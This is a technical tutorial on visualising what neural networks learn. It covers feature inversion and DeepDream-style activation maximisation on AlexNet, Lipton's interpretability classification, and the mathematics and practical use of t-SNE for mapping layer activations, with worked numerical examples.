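# Visualising what a neural network has learned: t-SNE maps, DeepDream-style image changes and inversion of CNN features

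## What is being visualised, and which method answers which question

Visualising a neural network means turning the numbers inside a trained network into pictures that a person can inspect. An image classifier takes the colour values of a photograph, passes them through a series of steps called layers, and calculates a score for each class in its training data. The layers produce lists of numbers, often tens or hundreds of thousands per layer, and people learn little from reading them.

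Three of the best-known methods for making such pictures are t-SNE, DeepDream and feature inversion. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) placed every data point on a two- or three-dimensional map. DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented in the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, alters a photograph so that a chosen layer responds to it more strongly. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) recovered a picture from a layer's numbers alone. Lipton (2016) grouped the three under visualisation in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, but they answer different questions about what a network has learned.

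### From pixels to class scores

AlexNet is a convenient network to learn on because it is small by current standards and Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a close copy of it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), meaning its early layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

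A filter is a block of numbers called weights. In AlexNet's first layer, each filter covers a patch of 11 × 11 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it has 363 weights. The network multiplies each colour value by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The result is called an activation, and a unit is the part of the network that computes one activation. A large activation means, roughly, that the patch matches the pattern in the weights.

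The filter then moves four pixels along and the calculation repeats. On an image 227 pixels wide this gives 55 positions across and 55 down, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55. (Krizhevsky and colleagues give the width as 224, which does not produce a whole number of positions; Mahendran and Vedaldi use 227.) The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 activations. The units that apply the same filter make up a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) pictures the layer as a cube, with position in the image along two axes and channels along the third. The activations in that cube for one image are the layer's representation of the image.

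Training fixes a network's weights, and the network then uses those same weights to compute new activations for each photograph.

Before the second layer, a pooling step shrinks the grid from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27. It keeps only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a channel and moves two positions at a time. The second layer then applies its own filters to the smaller grid. Because its inputs already summarise patches of the photograph, each of its units draws on a wider region than a first-layer unit does. The width of that region is the unit's receptive field. In the table, the activation counts come from Krizhevsky and colleagues and the receptive fields from Mahendran and Vedaldi.

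| Layer | Activations | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 | 11 × 11 |
| 2, convolutional | 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 | 51 × 51 |
| 3, convolutional | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 99 × 99 |
| 4, convolutional | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 131 × 131 |
| 5, convolutional | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 163 × 163 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | whole image |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | whole image |
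| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | whole image |

Another pooling step reduces the sixth layer's input to a 6 × 6 grid with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers. Unlike in the earlier layers, each of the sixth layer's 4,096 units has a separate weight for every input number. These account for nearly 38 million of the network's 60 million weights. The seventh layer is connected to the sixth layer's output in the same way. The eighth produces one score per class, and a formula called the softmax converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

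Papers usually call these layers conv1 to conv5 and fc6 to fc8. Mahendran and Vedaldi count 20 stages in the same network because they treat the output of each ReLU, pooling and normalisation step as a separate representation. So "the conv5 representation" can mean the values before or after the ReLU.

To see what the first-layer units respond to, one can look at their filters directly. These act on red, green and blue values, so they can be printed as small colour pictures, and Krizhevsky and colleagues found stripes of various angles and widths in them, along with blobs of colour. By the third layer this no longer works, because each filter has 3 × 3 × 256 weights and 256 channels cannot be printed as colours. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a progression from edges and corners, through components such as a door or a leaf, to entire buildings or trees in the last layers, but checking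 this for a particular unit requires an indirect method.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Most of the indirect methods use techniques from training. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much the network's error would change if each weight increased slightly. The training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next batch of images. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million photographs about 90 times in this way.

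The same calculation also works with the weights fixed and the pixels free to change. The program takes any number in the network, such as the score for "flamingo", and computes how fast it would rise if each colour value in the image rose slightly. The resulting list of slopes, one for each of the 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 colour values, is the gradient with respect to the input. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the flamingo score (gradient ascent), and subtracting it lowers the score (gradient descent). The slopes change with the image, so the program recomputes them before each new step, and it typically takes hundreds of steps.

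The gradient for a unit in the first layer can be worked out by hand. If x is the patch, w the filter and b the constant, the activation is max(0, w·x + b). While the activation is positive, its slope for each pixel value is the matching weight, so each step of gradient ascent adds a faint copy of the filter to the patch. After enough steps, the filter is plainly visible. If w·x + b is below zero, the unit outputs zero, and a tiny change to the pixels leaves it at zero. All the slopes are then zero, so gradient ascent cannot change the patch.

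Deeper in the network, backpropagation multiplies slopes layer by layer back to the pixels. A ReLU at zero blocks the gradient, and a max-pooling step passes it only to the largest input. Which ReLUs are at zero depends on the image, so the gradient changes as the image changes, and two runs from different starting images can end in different pictures.

The gradient can also be used without gradient ascent, to show which parts of a photograph matter most to a class score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes both a way to generate an artificial image representative of a class and a way to make a saliency map, which highlights these areas using the gradient for a given photograph. Lipton classes saliency maps as local explanations and cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

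An image can produce a high activation without being recognisable. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that optimising random noise towards a class such as "banana" works badly without a further constraint. An image prior supplies that constraint. It is a penalty or a generative model that steers the optimised image towards the look of natural pictures, for instance by favouring neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

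### Three questions and what each method optimises

| Question | Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the optimisation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs have similar representations at this layer? | t-SNE | The representations of many images | A map with one point per image | The positions of the points |
| What makes this part of the network respond? | Activation maximisation, DeepDream | The network, a target inside it and a starting image | An altered image | The pixels |
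| What information about the image survives at this layer? | Feature inversion | The network and one image's representation | A reconstructed image | The pixels |

Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simple way to find which images a network represents similarly. For each of five test photographs, they found the six training photographs whose 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer were closest to its own. The matches for a dog or an elephant were other dogs and elephants in various poses, and generally not close to the original pixel by pixel. t-SNE extends this comparison to a whole collection. Given 1,000 photographs, it takes the 4,096 activations for each and adjusts 2,000 coordinates, two per photograph, until photographs with similar activations tend to be near each other on the map.

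The network plays no part in that adjustment, since it runs only once per photograph to produce the lists. t-SNE would treat lists of survey answers the same way. As a result, a map can place dogs together without showing whether their ears, their fur or the lawn behind them caused the grouping.

Changing an input image to increase a chosen activation shows what can raise that activation. The target may be one unit, a channel, an entire layer or a class score, and the starting image may be noise or a photograph. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found several detectors for floppy ears, which appeared to differ in how droopy and how long the ears were and in what surrounded them. A verbal label such as "floppy ear" would have hidden those differences. However, the resulting image doesn't show whether the same unit influenced the score of a particular Labrador photograph.

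Inversion computes the representation, or code, of one photograph at a chosen layer and does not use the photograph again. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from random noise and changed the pixels until the new image had nearly the same code, using an image prior to keep the result looking natural. Whatever appears in the reconstruction must therefore come from the code or the prior. Usually many images fit a code about equally well. If the reconstructions show the object at different places or sizes, the layer has kept little information about place or size. A change that hardly affects the representation, such as moving or resizing the object in this case, is an invariance of the layer.

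The first layer produces nearly twice as many numbers as the image has colour values, and the seventh produces one for every 38 colour values. These sizes only hint at how much information about the image survives, because photographs are highly redundant and a single activation can take a great many values. To find out how much survives, one has to try to reconstruct the image from the layer's activations.

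*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), the follow-up by Mahendran and Vedaldi, treats the two methods that change pixels, inversion and activation maximisation, as searches for a pre-image, an image that produces a wanted response in the network. In inversion, the wanted response is a full list of activations with fixed values, and the search can stop once the mismatch is close to zero. In activation maximisation, it is a single number, as high as possible, and without a penalty the search may have no natural place to stop. The two methods differ by only a few lines of code, but they support very different conclusions. A lawn that reappears in an inversion from the seventh layer shows that information about the lawn reached that layer, but gives no evidence that the "Labrador" score depends on it.

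### Lipton's classification, and his warning

Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and he found that its meaning varied between papers. He sorted the meanings into two broad groups, transparency and post-hoc interpretation. Transparency concerns how a model works. In its strictest form, a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time, which rules out AlexNet with its 60 million weights. Post-hoc interpretation extracts useful information from a model after training without changing it. This does not reduce the model's accuracy, but it often reveals little about how the model works.

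Lipton's scheme places visualisation in the post-hoc group, together with explanations in words, local explanations such as saliency maps, and explanations by similar examples, though he notes that the division is not absolute. He describes the three methods briefly. For DeepDream, he mentions the dog faces that spread across the altered images, probably because the training set contained so many animals.

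Lipton's description of inversion is too generous, or at least ambiguous. He reports high-fidelity recovery of the original image from a "reasonably high-level" representation, "level 6 of an AlexNet". Mahendran and Vedaldi claim photographic faithfulness for the convolutional layers, though with more blur in deeper layers. From the fully connected layers, which start at the sixth layer, they recovered a composition of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. If Lipton meant the sixth of their 20 stages, he was referring to the ReLU after the second convolution, where fidelity is good but the representation is hardly high-level.

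Lipton warns that a method tuned to satisfy people's subjective demands may produce "misleading but plausible explanations", whether or not its designer intends it. For anyone looking at these pictures, this warning matters more than the rest of his paper. He compares the problem to hiring and college admissions, where officials have disguised racial or gender discrimination by crediting decisions to virtues like leadership or originality.

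When a method makes pictures, somebody has to decide when a picture is good enough. Mahendran and Vedaldi could have set the strength of their image prior by a purely numerical criterion, but they chose to judge partly by eye because the method should give "visually meaningful" images. That is reasonable for a visualisation, but it means that the images are legible partly because of their choices, so their legibility cannot count as a finding about the network. A t-SNE user who tries several settings and keeps the map with the tidiest clusters has the same problem. Olah and colleagues came to a similar view about their own interactive displays. They expect the test of a trustworthy display to be whether people can use it without being led to wrong conclusions about the model.

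Lipton argues that a paper offering a post-hoc interpretation should state a clear objective and then give evidence that the interpretation achieves it. He does not spell out what would count as evidence for a picture, but this is not hard to work out for simple claims. If someone uses a t-SNE map to show that a layer separates dogs from cats, the test is to count how often an image's nearest neighbours in the original 4,096 activations share its label. If the claim is that a unit detects floppy ears, its activation should be high on photographs of floppy-eared animals and low on otherwise similar photographs without floppy ears. If an inversion is supposed to show that colour survives to the seventh layer, inverting the codes from a red car and a blue car should produce a red car and a blue car, using the same prior and starting noise.

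## How t-SNE places points on a map

t-SNE first converts the distances between the images' lists of numbers into affinities, scores between 0 and 1 for how strongly two images count as neighbours. It scores the points on the map in a similar way, and then moves them until the two sets of affinities agree as closely as possible.

The name stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. The method builds on stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis (2002) presented in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding*. SNE already had the affinities, the perplexity setting and the gradient descent on map positions. Van der Maaten and Hinton made two changes. They gave each pair of points a single affinity instead of one in each direction, an idea they took from a 2007 paper by Cook and colleagues. They also switched to a t-distribution for converting map distances into affinities,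 which is where the "t" in the name comes from.

### From distances to affinities

The calculation starts with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on one data point i. The affinity of another point j is the height of the curve at j's distance, divided by the total of the heights for all points other than i:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for image i, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists, and σᵢ is the width of the curve around i. The division makes the affinities from i add up to 1. One can read p(j|i) as the probability of picking j as i's neighbour when closer points are more likely to be picked. A point is never its own neighbour, so p(i|i) is zero.

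Suppose points A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and every width is 1. B and C are at distances 1 and 3 from A, where the curve has heights exp(−1/2) = 0.607 and exp(−9/2) = 0.011. Dividing each height by their total gives B an affinity of about 0.982 and C about 0.018. B's affinity is more than fifty times C's, although C is only three times as far away.

Perplexity measures how many neighbours a point effectively has. It equals 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the point's affinities in bits. If 30 points share the affinity equally and the rest get nothing, the perplexity is 30. For A, the entropy is 0.13 bits and the perplexity is about 1.09, so A effectively has barely more than one neighbour. B's affinities are 0.818 for A and 0.182 for C, which give a perplexity of 1.61. C's affinities are 0.924 for B and 0.076 for A, which give a perplexity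 of 1.31.

The user chooses one perplexity for the whole data set, typically between 5 and 50, and the program finds the width that gives each point that perplexity. A wider curve evens out the affinities and raises the perplexity, so the program can search by repeatedly halving the range of possible widths. Suppose the target perplexity is 1.5. For A, a width of 1 gives a perplexity of 1.09, which is too low, and a width of 2 gives 1.79, which is too high. A width of 1.5 gives 1.51, and a few more halvings lead to a width of 1.49. The same search gives B a width of 0.91 and C a width of 1.17. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that only one width fits each point.

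With these widths, each of the three points has 0.86 of its affinity with its nearer neighbour and 0.14 with the other, although the distances differ. The search has removed most of the information about how far apart the points are but kept the order of their neighbours. In a large data set, it also removes most of the information about density. A point in a sparse region gets a wide curve and a point in a dense region gets a narrow one, so both have the same effective number of neighbours.

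The affinities so far run in one direction, and the two directions can disagree. With all widths at 1, B's affinity from A is 0.982 but A's from B is 0.818. t-SNE adds the two and divides by twice the number of points n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

For the three points, this gives affinities of 0.300 for A and B, 0.184 for B and C, and 0.016 for A and C. The affinities of the whole data set now add up to 1 when each pair is counted in both directions.

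Using a single Gaussian width for all pairs would be a simpler way to get symmetrical scores, but van der Maaten and Hinton rejected it because it handles outliers badly. If C were at 30 instead of 3, all its affinities would be almost zero, and its place on the map would hardly affect the result. Under the formula above, C's affinities for the other points still add up to 1. Nearly all of that total goes to B, so the pair B and C keeps an affinity of about 1/6.

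### The cost of a bad map

On the map, each image i has a position yᵢ. t-SNE scores a pair of map points with the curve 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between them, and divides by the total over all pairs:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Z, where Z = Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This is the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, also known as the Cauchy distribution. All map points share the same curve, so there is no width to search for. The mismatch between the two sets of affinities is their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

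C = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

C is zero when every q equals its p and positive otherwise. It penalises separating close neighbours more than placing dissimilar images together, because it weights each pair's term by p, the pair's affinity in the data. If two images are close neighbours, with p = 0.1, but the map separates them so that q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 to C. If two dissimilar images with p = 0.001 sit close together on the map, with q = 0.1, their term is 0.001 × ln 0.01, or about −0.005, which slightly lowers the sum.

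Placing dissimilar points close together also raises the total penalty. The map affinities, q, must add up to 1, so giving more to one pair leaves less for the others, and the penalty appears in the other pairs' terms. Adding q − p to every term attributes it to the dissimilar pair instead, and leaves the total unchanged because the p's and the q's both add up to 1. A pair of neighbours placed far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, then contributes 0.36, while a dissimilar pair placed close together, with those values swapped, contributes 0.09, a ratio of nearly four to one. With 0.0001 in place of 0.001, the ratio is about six to one.

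As a result, t-SNE prioritises keeping neighbours together. Hinton and Roweis also saw value in SNE's smaller penalty for placing widely separated data points close together on the map. Some earlier methods, such as locally linear embedding (LLE), could do this without any penalty.

### Crowding and the heavy tail

SNE also used a Gaussian on the map, with the curve exp(−d²), but this runs into a lack of room. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, only about one in a thousand lies within half the radius of the centre, since (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, compared with a quarter on a flat disc. So a data point in ten dimensions can have a few close neighbours and an enormous number of moderately distant ones, and a flat map that shows the close ones at the right distance has far too little space for the rest. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. It can affect ordinary data,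 since they put the intrinsic dimension of handwritten digit images at about ten.

SNE places moderately distant points too far out on the map, and each of them then exerts a small pull inwards. There are enough of these pulls to crush the map towards its centre and close the gaps between clusters.

To fix this, t-SNE uses a curve with a heavier tail, which falls more slowly at large distances. The table gives the map distance at which each curve reaches a given value, before that value is divided by the total.

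| Value of the curve | Distance under exp(−d²) | Distance under 1/(1 + d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 | 3.03 | 99.99 |

Close neighbours sit at almost the same distance under both curves. A pair with the value 0.01 may lie nearly five times as far apart under the heavy-tailed curve, which creates the missing room. The drawback is that long distances on the map no longer correspond in any simple way to long distances in the data.

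Cook and colleagues had tried to relieve the crowding in 2007 with a variant called UNI-SNE, which gave every map affinity a small constant floor. The floor pushes dissimilar points slightly apart. But if two halves of a cluster separate early on, nearly all of the map affinity between them comes from the floor and hardly changes when they approach each other, so no force brings them back together. The Student t curve avoids this problem because it still slopes noticeably at long range. At that range it behaves like 1/d², so two distant clusters interact in much the same way as two distant points.

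### Attraction and repulsion

To see which way the points move, write wᵢⱼ for 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), so that qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ/Z. Since the p's add up to 1, the cost becomes

C = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + log Z + a constant

The first term shrinks when points with high affinity in the data move closer together, while the second shrinks when points spread out, whatever their affinities. The map settles where these two effects balance.

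Differentiating with respect to yᵢ turns the two terms into forces. The slope of log(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) is 2wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ), and each pair appears twice in the sum, so the first term contributes 4 Σⱼ pᵢⱼwᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ). In the second term, the slope of wᵢⱼ is −2wᵢⱼ²(yᵢ − yⱼ). After the division by Z this contributes −4 Σⱼ qᵢⱼwᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ). Together they give the gradient in the 2008 paper:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

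Gradient descent moves yᵢ against the gradient, so the program has to subtract the gradient, although the paper's pseudocode adds it. If p is larger than q, the pair are weaker neighbours in the map than in the data, and the two points attract each other. If q is larger, they repel each other.

Suppose the map of the three points is also a line, with A, B and C starting at 0, 1 and 3, as in the data.

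| Pair | Distance on the map | Affinity in the data (p) | Affinity on the map (q) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.313 | weak repulsion |
| B and C | 2 | 0.184 | 0.125 | attraction |
| A and C | 3 | 0.016 | 0.063 | repulsion |

A perfect copy of the data is not the best map, because t-SNE uses different curves to turn distances into similarities in the data and in the map. The gradient is 0.081 for A, −0.120 for B and 0.039 for C. If the program subtracts these amounts, A moves from 0 to −0.08, B from 1 to 1.12 and C from 3 to 2.96. This widens the gap between A and B, narrows the gap between B and C, and reduces the loss from 0.076 to 0.063.

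Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted the force between two points against their distance in the data and their distance on the map. In the plot for SNE, the strongest attraction is about 19 and the strongest repulsion about 1, so SNE barely pushes apart two dissimilar images that land next to each other. In t-SNE the two forces are of similar size. Its repulsion also stays bounded, whereas UNI-SNE's grows with the distance between very dissimilar points and can drive them much too far apart.

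### Early exaggeration

The program first places the map points at random very close to the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate. It then takes about 1,000 steps, adding part of the previous movement to each new one (momentum), which speeds up progress in directions where the slope stays the same. The cost function has many local minima, so two random starts can lead to different maps, though the 2008 paper found little variation in quality between runs. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends choosing the starting positions based on the data instead of at random.

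The main danger is that parts of one cluster get stuck on opposite sides of another. Early exaggeration makes this less likely. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the p's by 4. The q's still add up to 1, so nearly all of them are too small, and the optimisation mainly enlarges those that match the largest p's. The clusters contract, and the empty space around them lets them move past one another. They expand again when the multiplier returns to 1.

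Exaggeration multiplies the attraction between points by a constant and leaves the repulsion unchanged (Linderman, Rachh and colleagues, 2017, *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding*). The same paper cites a proof by Linderman and Steinerberger that, with the right multiplier, t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. Bergam and colleagues cite Cai and Ma's related result that this phase becomes equivalent, in the limit, to spectral clustering, an older technique that groups points using the eigenvectors of a matrix of their similarities. The large-scale arrangement of a map therefore depends a good deal on the first few hundred steps, before the map has any recognisable structure.

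In *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, Van der Maaten (2014) raised the multiplier from its 2008 value to 12 for the first 250 steps, because he had found that exaggeration matters more in larger data sets, where the clusters have less room to move.

### The 2008 comparison on handwritten digits

Hinton and Roweis had tested SNE on 16 × 16 pixel scans of only the digits 0 to 4. This left out similar-looking pairs such as 3 and 5 or 7 and 9, and they reported that SNE separated very similar pairs less cleanly when there were more classes. The experiment in the 2008 paper used all ten digits.

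Van der Maaten and Hinton drew 6,000 images at random from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. They reduced each image's 784 pixel values to 30 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then ran t-SNE, with a perplexity of 40, and seven competing methods on these numbers. The paper itself shows the results of three competitors. Sammon mapping is designed to preserve all distances, with extra weight on short ones. Isomap preserves distances along a network of neighbours, and LLE describes each point as a combination of its neighbours. The other four, including SNE, are in the supplement. The digit labels were used only to colour the finished maps.

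Sammon mapping produced a ball in which only the 0s, 1s and 7s were somewhat separated. Isomap and LLE produced large overlaps between digits. The t-SNE map separated the ten digits almost completely and arranged the 1s by slant. Most of the points in the wrong cluster represented distorted digits, many of them hard for a person to identify.

"Visualizing Data using t-SNE" evaluates these maps by eye and reports error rates only for a second map of 6,000 digits, made with a modified version of t-SNE. In this version, the affinity between two displayed digits depends on random walks through a network of neighbours that contains all 60,000 images. A classifier that gives each digit the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.13% on the map and 5.75% on the original pixels.

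The figures support the conclusion that the map lost very little of the information about which digit is which, a striking result for two coordinates per image. They do not show that reducing 784 dimensions to two improves the data, because the random walks drew on 54,000 images that the map does not display, and the digits held back for testing the classifier had already helped to shape the map.

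In the main paper's other two data sets, t-SNE grouped images with similar pixel values, and these groups did not always match the person or object shown. In 400 photographs of 40 faces, it split some people's ten pictures into two groups, usually because the head faced another way, or because of glasses or a very different expression. In 1,440 photographs of 20 rotating objects, the photographs of many objects formed closed loops, but those of four toy cars lay side by side, matched by orientation. Two different cars facing the same way can have more similar pixel values than two views of one car.

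All three experiments used pixels, without a neural network. They are evidence that t-SNE can display groups that exist in its input, but they don't test what a network has learned. The paper does suggest running t-SNE on learned representations, such as the output of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. The reason given is that Euclidean distances between pixels were expected to work poorly for data with very many intrinsic dimensions.

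### Avoiding the comparison of all pairs

Each step of t-SNE compares every map point with every other. For the 70,000 images in MNIST, this means about 2.4 billion pairs at each of 1,000 steps. The 2008 paper described the method as infeasible for much more than 10,000 points. In 2002, Hinton and Roweis had already suggested borrowing methods from physicists, who face the same problem when they simulate gravity between stars.

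The attraction is the easier part to compute because almost all the affinities in the data are practically zero and the program can drop them. Van der Maaten (2013), in *Barnes-Hut-SNE*, kept only the nearest neighbours of each point, three times as many as the perplexity. With a perplexity of 50, this is 150 neighbours instead of 69,999. He found them with a vantage-point tree, which divides the data into nested balls. The search can skip a whole ball if nothing inside it could be closer than the neighbours already found. The data do not change, so the program runs this search only once.

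Repulsion acts between all pairs of points and changes at every step. To approximate it, van der Maaten adapted the Barnes-Hut algorithm from astronomy. The program divides the map into four squares, divides each of those into four again, and continues until no square holds more than one point. For every square, it stores the number of points inside and their average position. When it computes the repulsion on a point, it treats a small, distant square with 100 points as one point that counts 100 times. A threshold called θ sets how small and distant a square has to be. If θ is zero, the program computes the repulsion between every pair.

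With θ at 0.5, van der Maaten mapped all 70,000 digits in 751 seconds on a laptop. He did not run the original algorithm on the full set, but estimated that it would have taken many days. On smaller samples, where he could run both algorithms, their maps had almost the same nearest-neighbour errors. The faster algorithm mapped 1.1 million short speech segments in just under four hours.

Two of his test sets consisted of network activations. One came from a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 1,024 activations per image from the last convolutional layer. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the two-dimensional map misclassified 24.7% of the test images, compared with 18.7% for the network itself. The other test set came from 630,420 images of house numbers photographed for Google Street View. Most of the images the network misclassified lay in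 a central region of the map where the classes overlapped. In both cases the network had learned from the labels, so its training partly explains the separation.

Linderman and colleagues sped up the repulsion calculation further by laying a regular grid over the map. Their program spreads each point's contribution over nearby grid nodes, computes the interactions between nodes, and interpolates the results back to the points. The interaction between two nodes depends only on the distance and direction between them. On an evenly spaced grid, this makes the middle step a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform computes quickly. The first and last steps take time proportional to the number of points. For a million points in two dimensions, the method computed the gradients 30 times faster than Barnes-Hut, at comparable accuracy.

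After this speed-up, computing attraction took longer than computing repulsion for two-dimensional maps, according to *Spaceland Embedding of Sparse Stochastic Graphs* (2019), and both fast methods are much slower for three-dimensional maps. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that current programs handle tens of millions of points.

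### How UMAP differs

UMAP (2018) is the best-known alternative to t-SNE and grew out of an accelerated variant of it. Like t-SNE, it balances attraction between neighbours against repulsion between all points. The main difference, according to de Bodt and colleagues, is that UMAP's objective attracts neighbours more strongly, which makes its clusters more compact. Other differences, such as how UMAP weights the links between neighbours, matter little. De Bodt and colleagues ran both methods on a language model's representations of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, whereas t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries within the topic of world countries. Both maps came from the same representations, so tighter clusters in a UMAP plot are not evidence that the network separates its classes more sharply.

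## Making a t-SNE map of a layer

To map a layer, one runs a set of inputs through the trained network, saves each input's activations at that layer as a row of a table, and gives the table to a t-SNE program. Current programs have reasonable default settings, so the choices made before running t-SNE matter at least as much as the settings. The running example uses 10,000 photographs and the seventh layer of AlexNet, which produces 4,096 activations per photograph.

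### Inputs and layer

It is safer to map held-out images, because the network was fitted to its training photographs and may separate them more cleanly than new ones. The example uses all 50 photographs per class for 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's validation set. Taking ten from every class would give the same number of images, but each would have only nine others from its own class. At a perplexity of 30, most of its effective neighbours would then have to come from other classes, and the map would look blurred even if the layer separated the classes perfectly.

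The selection of images also limits what the map can show. Almost any late layer will separate dogs from lorries and flowers, but separating twenty breeds of terrier is a harder test.

The choice of layer depends on the question. AlexNet's eighth layer contains one score per class, so a map of it mostly shows the network's answers. To find out where in the network a distinction appears, one can map the same photographs at several layers with the same settings. The values after the ReLU are usually better to map because the next layer receives those. Before the ReLU, activations of −1 and −10 are nine apart, although the ReLU sets both to zero.

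Two mistakes are easy to make at this stage. The first is leaving dropout on. During training, dropout randomly sets half of the activations in AlexNet's sixth and seventh layers to zero. If it stays on, the same photograph gives different activations each time, so running a batch twice exposes the mistake. The second is cropping the photographs or adjusting their colours differently than in training. This usually lowers the network's accuracy, so it can often be detected by comparing the accuracy on the 10,000 photographs with the expected accuracy.

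The resulting table has 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns. At four bytes per number it takes up 164 megabytes.

### One vector per input

A fully connected layer already produces one vector, or list of numbers, per photograph, but a convolutional layer produces a grid of vectors. AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 × 13 positions with 256 channels each. Joining all 43,264 activations into one vector makes the distances between photographs depend on where things are in the picture.

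Suppose a channel responds to dog faces, with an activation of 10 at the face's position and zero at the other 168. If a second photograph shows the same face at another position, the two vectors differ by 10 in two places, and the distance between them is √200, or about 14.1. A photograph without a dog is 10 away from either, so t-SNE would treat it as the closer neighbour.

Averaging each channel over the grid removes this problem and leaves 256 numbers. Both dog photographs then score 10/169 = 0.06 on this channel, but so does a photograph with a faint response of 0.06 everywhere. Taking each channel's maximum preserves small, strong responses, but a photograph with a single stray response can then score as high as one full of dogs. Averaging is a reasonable start for comparing what the photographs contain, while the full grid makes sense if their composition matters. If a map groups photographs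 by which side the object is on, position is dominating the distances.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, divide the input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Each layer computes one vector per token. Averaging these vectors is again the simplest option. In a language model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text, which is a reason to use it alone. However, that vector may also reflect the last token itself, so the map may separate questions from statements because of the question mark. Some models have a special token whose vector was trained to summarise the input.

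Programs often add padding tokens to make all texts in a batch equally long. If the average includes these tokens, the map may sort the texts by length. Colouring the points by length will show whether this has happened.

### Scaling, distance and a first PCA

Most t-SNE programs use straight-line (Euclidean) distance by default. Two photographs with the same pattern of activations can then be far apart just because one produces stronger activations overall. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the vectors. Scaling every vector to length 1 has the same effect, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors. De Bodt and colleagues did this for their Wikipedia map so that both distances would give the same nearest neighbours. The example also scales its vectors. If overall strength is of interest, the vectors should keep their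 lengths.

Standardising gives each column of the table a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, which makes sense for measurements in different units, such as metres and kilograms. In a table of activations, it can greatly increase the influence of rare responses. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for 20 of the 10,000 photographs and zero for the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.22, so standardising increases the difference between "on" and "off" from 5 to about 22. For a unit that is on for half of the photographs, the same difference shrinks to 2. Small, tight clusters of photographs that share a single active unit are a sign of this effect. Kobak and Berens do not standardise gene activity by default, because their measurements are already on the same scale, though they saw clearer separation between some clusters when they did.

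Next, PCA can reduce the 4,096 columns to 50. The documentation for *TSNE* in the Python library scikit-learn highly recommends reducing the data to about this size when there are very many columns, to suppress noise and speed up the distance calculations. Kobak and Berens found that this step had little influence on their maps and use it mainly for speed. De Bodt and colleagues warn that it can change the result, especially if PCA discards much of the variance. In their two data sets from cell biology, 50 components retained 63% and 60% of the variance.

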